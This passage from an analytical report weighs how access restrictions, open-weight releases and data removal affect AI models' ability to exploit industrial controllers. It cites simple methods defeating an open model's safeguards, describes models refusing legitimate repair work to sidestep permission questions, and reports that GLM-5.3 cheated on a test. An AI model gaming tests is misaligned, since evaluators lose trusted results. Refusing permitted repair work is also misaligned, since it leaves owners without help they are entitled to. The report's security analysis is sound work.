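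Permission is another obstacle. In a dispute like Newag's, an AI company that allows only "authorised" work would have to decide whether the operator's permission is enough, and it could understandably refuse to help to avoid that decision.

A repairer can still try the ordinary models, which may well explain decompiled code without refusing. The WAGO and Danfoss experiments both used models on general sale, though security companies may have had looser limits on them. An official access category for repair would help more. AI companies could ask for proof of ownership and a written request from the owner, and limit the work to a device on the workshop's bench. A thief could forge these documents, but forging them for a single tractor would do little to speed up an attack on a water system.

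### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can't check who uses the model, watch for misuse or take it back.

Forescout's tests show that this gap in the restrictions has grown quickly. In 2025 the open models it tested did badly even at finding simple flaws. By 2026 every model it tested could find them, and two of the four that wrote a simple exploit unaided were open-weight, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex refused both exploit exercises, although an older OpenAI model had helped with them a year earlier. A user could have responded to the refusal by switching to Kimi. But Forescout also found that criminals had largely abandoned specialised underground models for commercial services and open models. Limits on commercial services therefore still affect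 some attackers, and the companies can close their accounts.

The British institute AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones by four to seven months on security tasks, down from an earlier gap of six to ten months. Anthropic's experience fits this estimate. In April, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because the model could build complete exploits by itself. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August.

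In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of the model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 too has strong abilities to build complete exploits. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports 50 successes in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, simple methods defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also judged GLM-5.3 the open-weight model with the strongest security abilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the previous version, had found that safeguards on open-weight models don't hold once users run the models on their own machines.

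Z.ai itself had tried a milder restriction. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and delayed releasing the weights. The two-week delay was hardly enough time to write a patch for a PLC, let alone install it.

Blanco reports that on 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert said the case for banning open models was weakened because nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month. This is a fair reply to the most alarming predictions, but a month is short, and investigators usually can't tell which model an attacker used. Open models also serve people whom the vetting programmes leave out. A repair workshop can run GLM-5.3 without permission, though it would have to buy or rent powerful hardware. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can also benefit defenders.

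Restricting access therefore gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on how fast they can use it. Anthropic reports that selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models became available. A company that updates its own software can fix many of its flaws in five months. But in the earlier example of a flaw in shared network software, the fix took an average of 15 months to reach Northby's pump station, ten months after a five-month head start would have ended.

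### Removing attack material from training

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, tried to make its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The company announced the model in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that AI could speed up hacking.

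*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the removed material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Removing the material took away about a sixth of the improvement since K3, so the released model is still far better at this work than K3. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, and an attacker could use it instead.

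The cut looks larger when measured by failures, since the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. This would matter to an attacker who needs one particular exploit, but many attackers can choose among several flaws. If a controller has two known flaws and the model's chance of exploiting each is the same as its test score, the model will exploit at least one 99% of the time without the cuts and 96% of the time with them.

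Moonshot's attempt is still useful because it shows that a company can remove some of this ability and keep a model that programs well. The small effect is not surprising, since a model that understands programs well can work out a good deal about attacking them from ordinary code. The removal also may not last, because others can train an open-weight model further. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that Z.ai made all of that model's gains by training its predecessor further.

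### What general hacking scores tell owners of controllers

None of these scores comes from a test on PLCs. GLM-5.3's best-known result, 84.5% on CyberGym, is for finding known flaws in software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used browser flaws and a simulated office network. Such results probably apply best to equipment that resembles ordinary computers, like the web interface of the Danfoss controllers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Controller owners often wait much longer for fixes, so this is a bad sign for them, even though a browser is very different from a PLC.

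The scores are less informative about a controller like the WAGO, whose crashes revealed little. They also don't measure how well a model can reach a pump on a segmented network or cause a physical effect.

Even for ordinary software, a good score on exercises can mislead. Kimi K2.5 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on Forescout's exploit exercises. When Forescout then had both search OpenNDS, a real program that runs login pages for public Wi-Fi, Opus found a serious flaw in three of five runs, while Kimi's five runs produced only false reports. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular found GLM-5.3 had cheated to get some of its correct answers, which would not help it against a real controller.

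A better test for owners would give models the binary firmware of several unfamiliar PLCs, along with real devices for testing, and record how much human help each success needed. Forescout's experience suggests that the budget should cover replacing controllers that break during the test.
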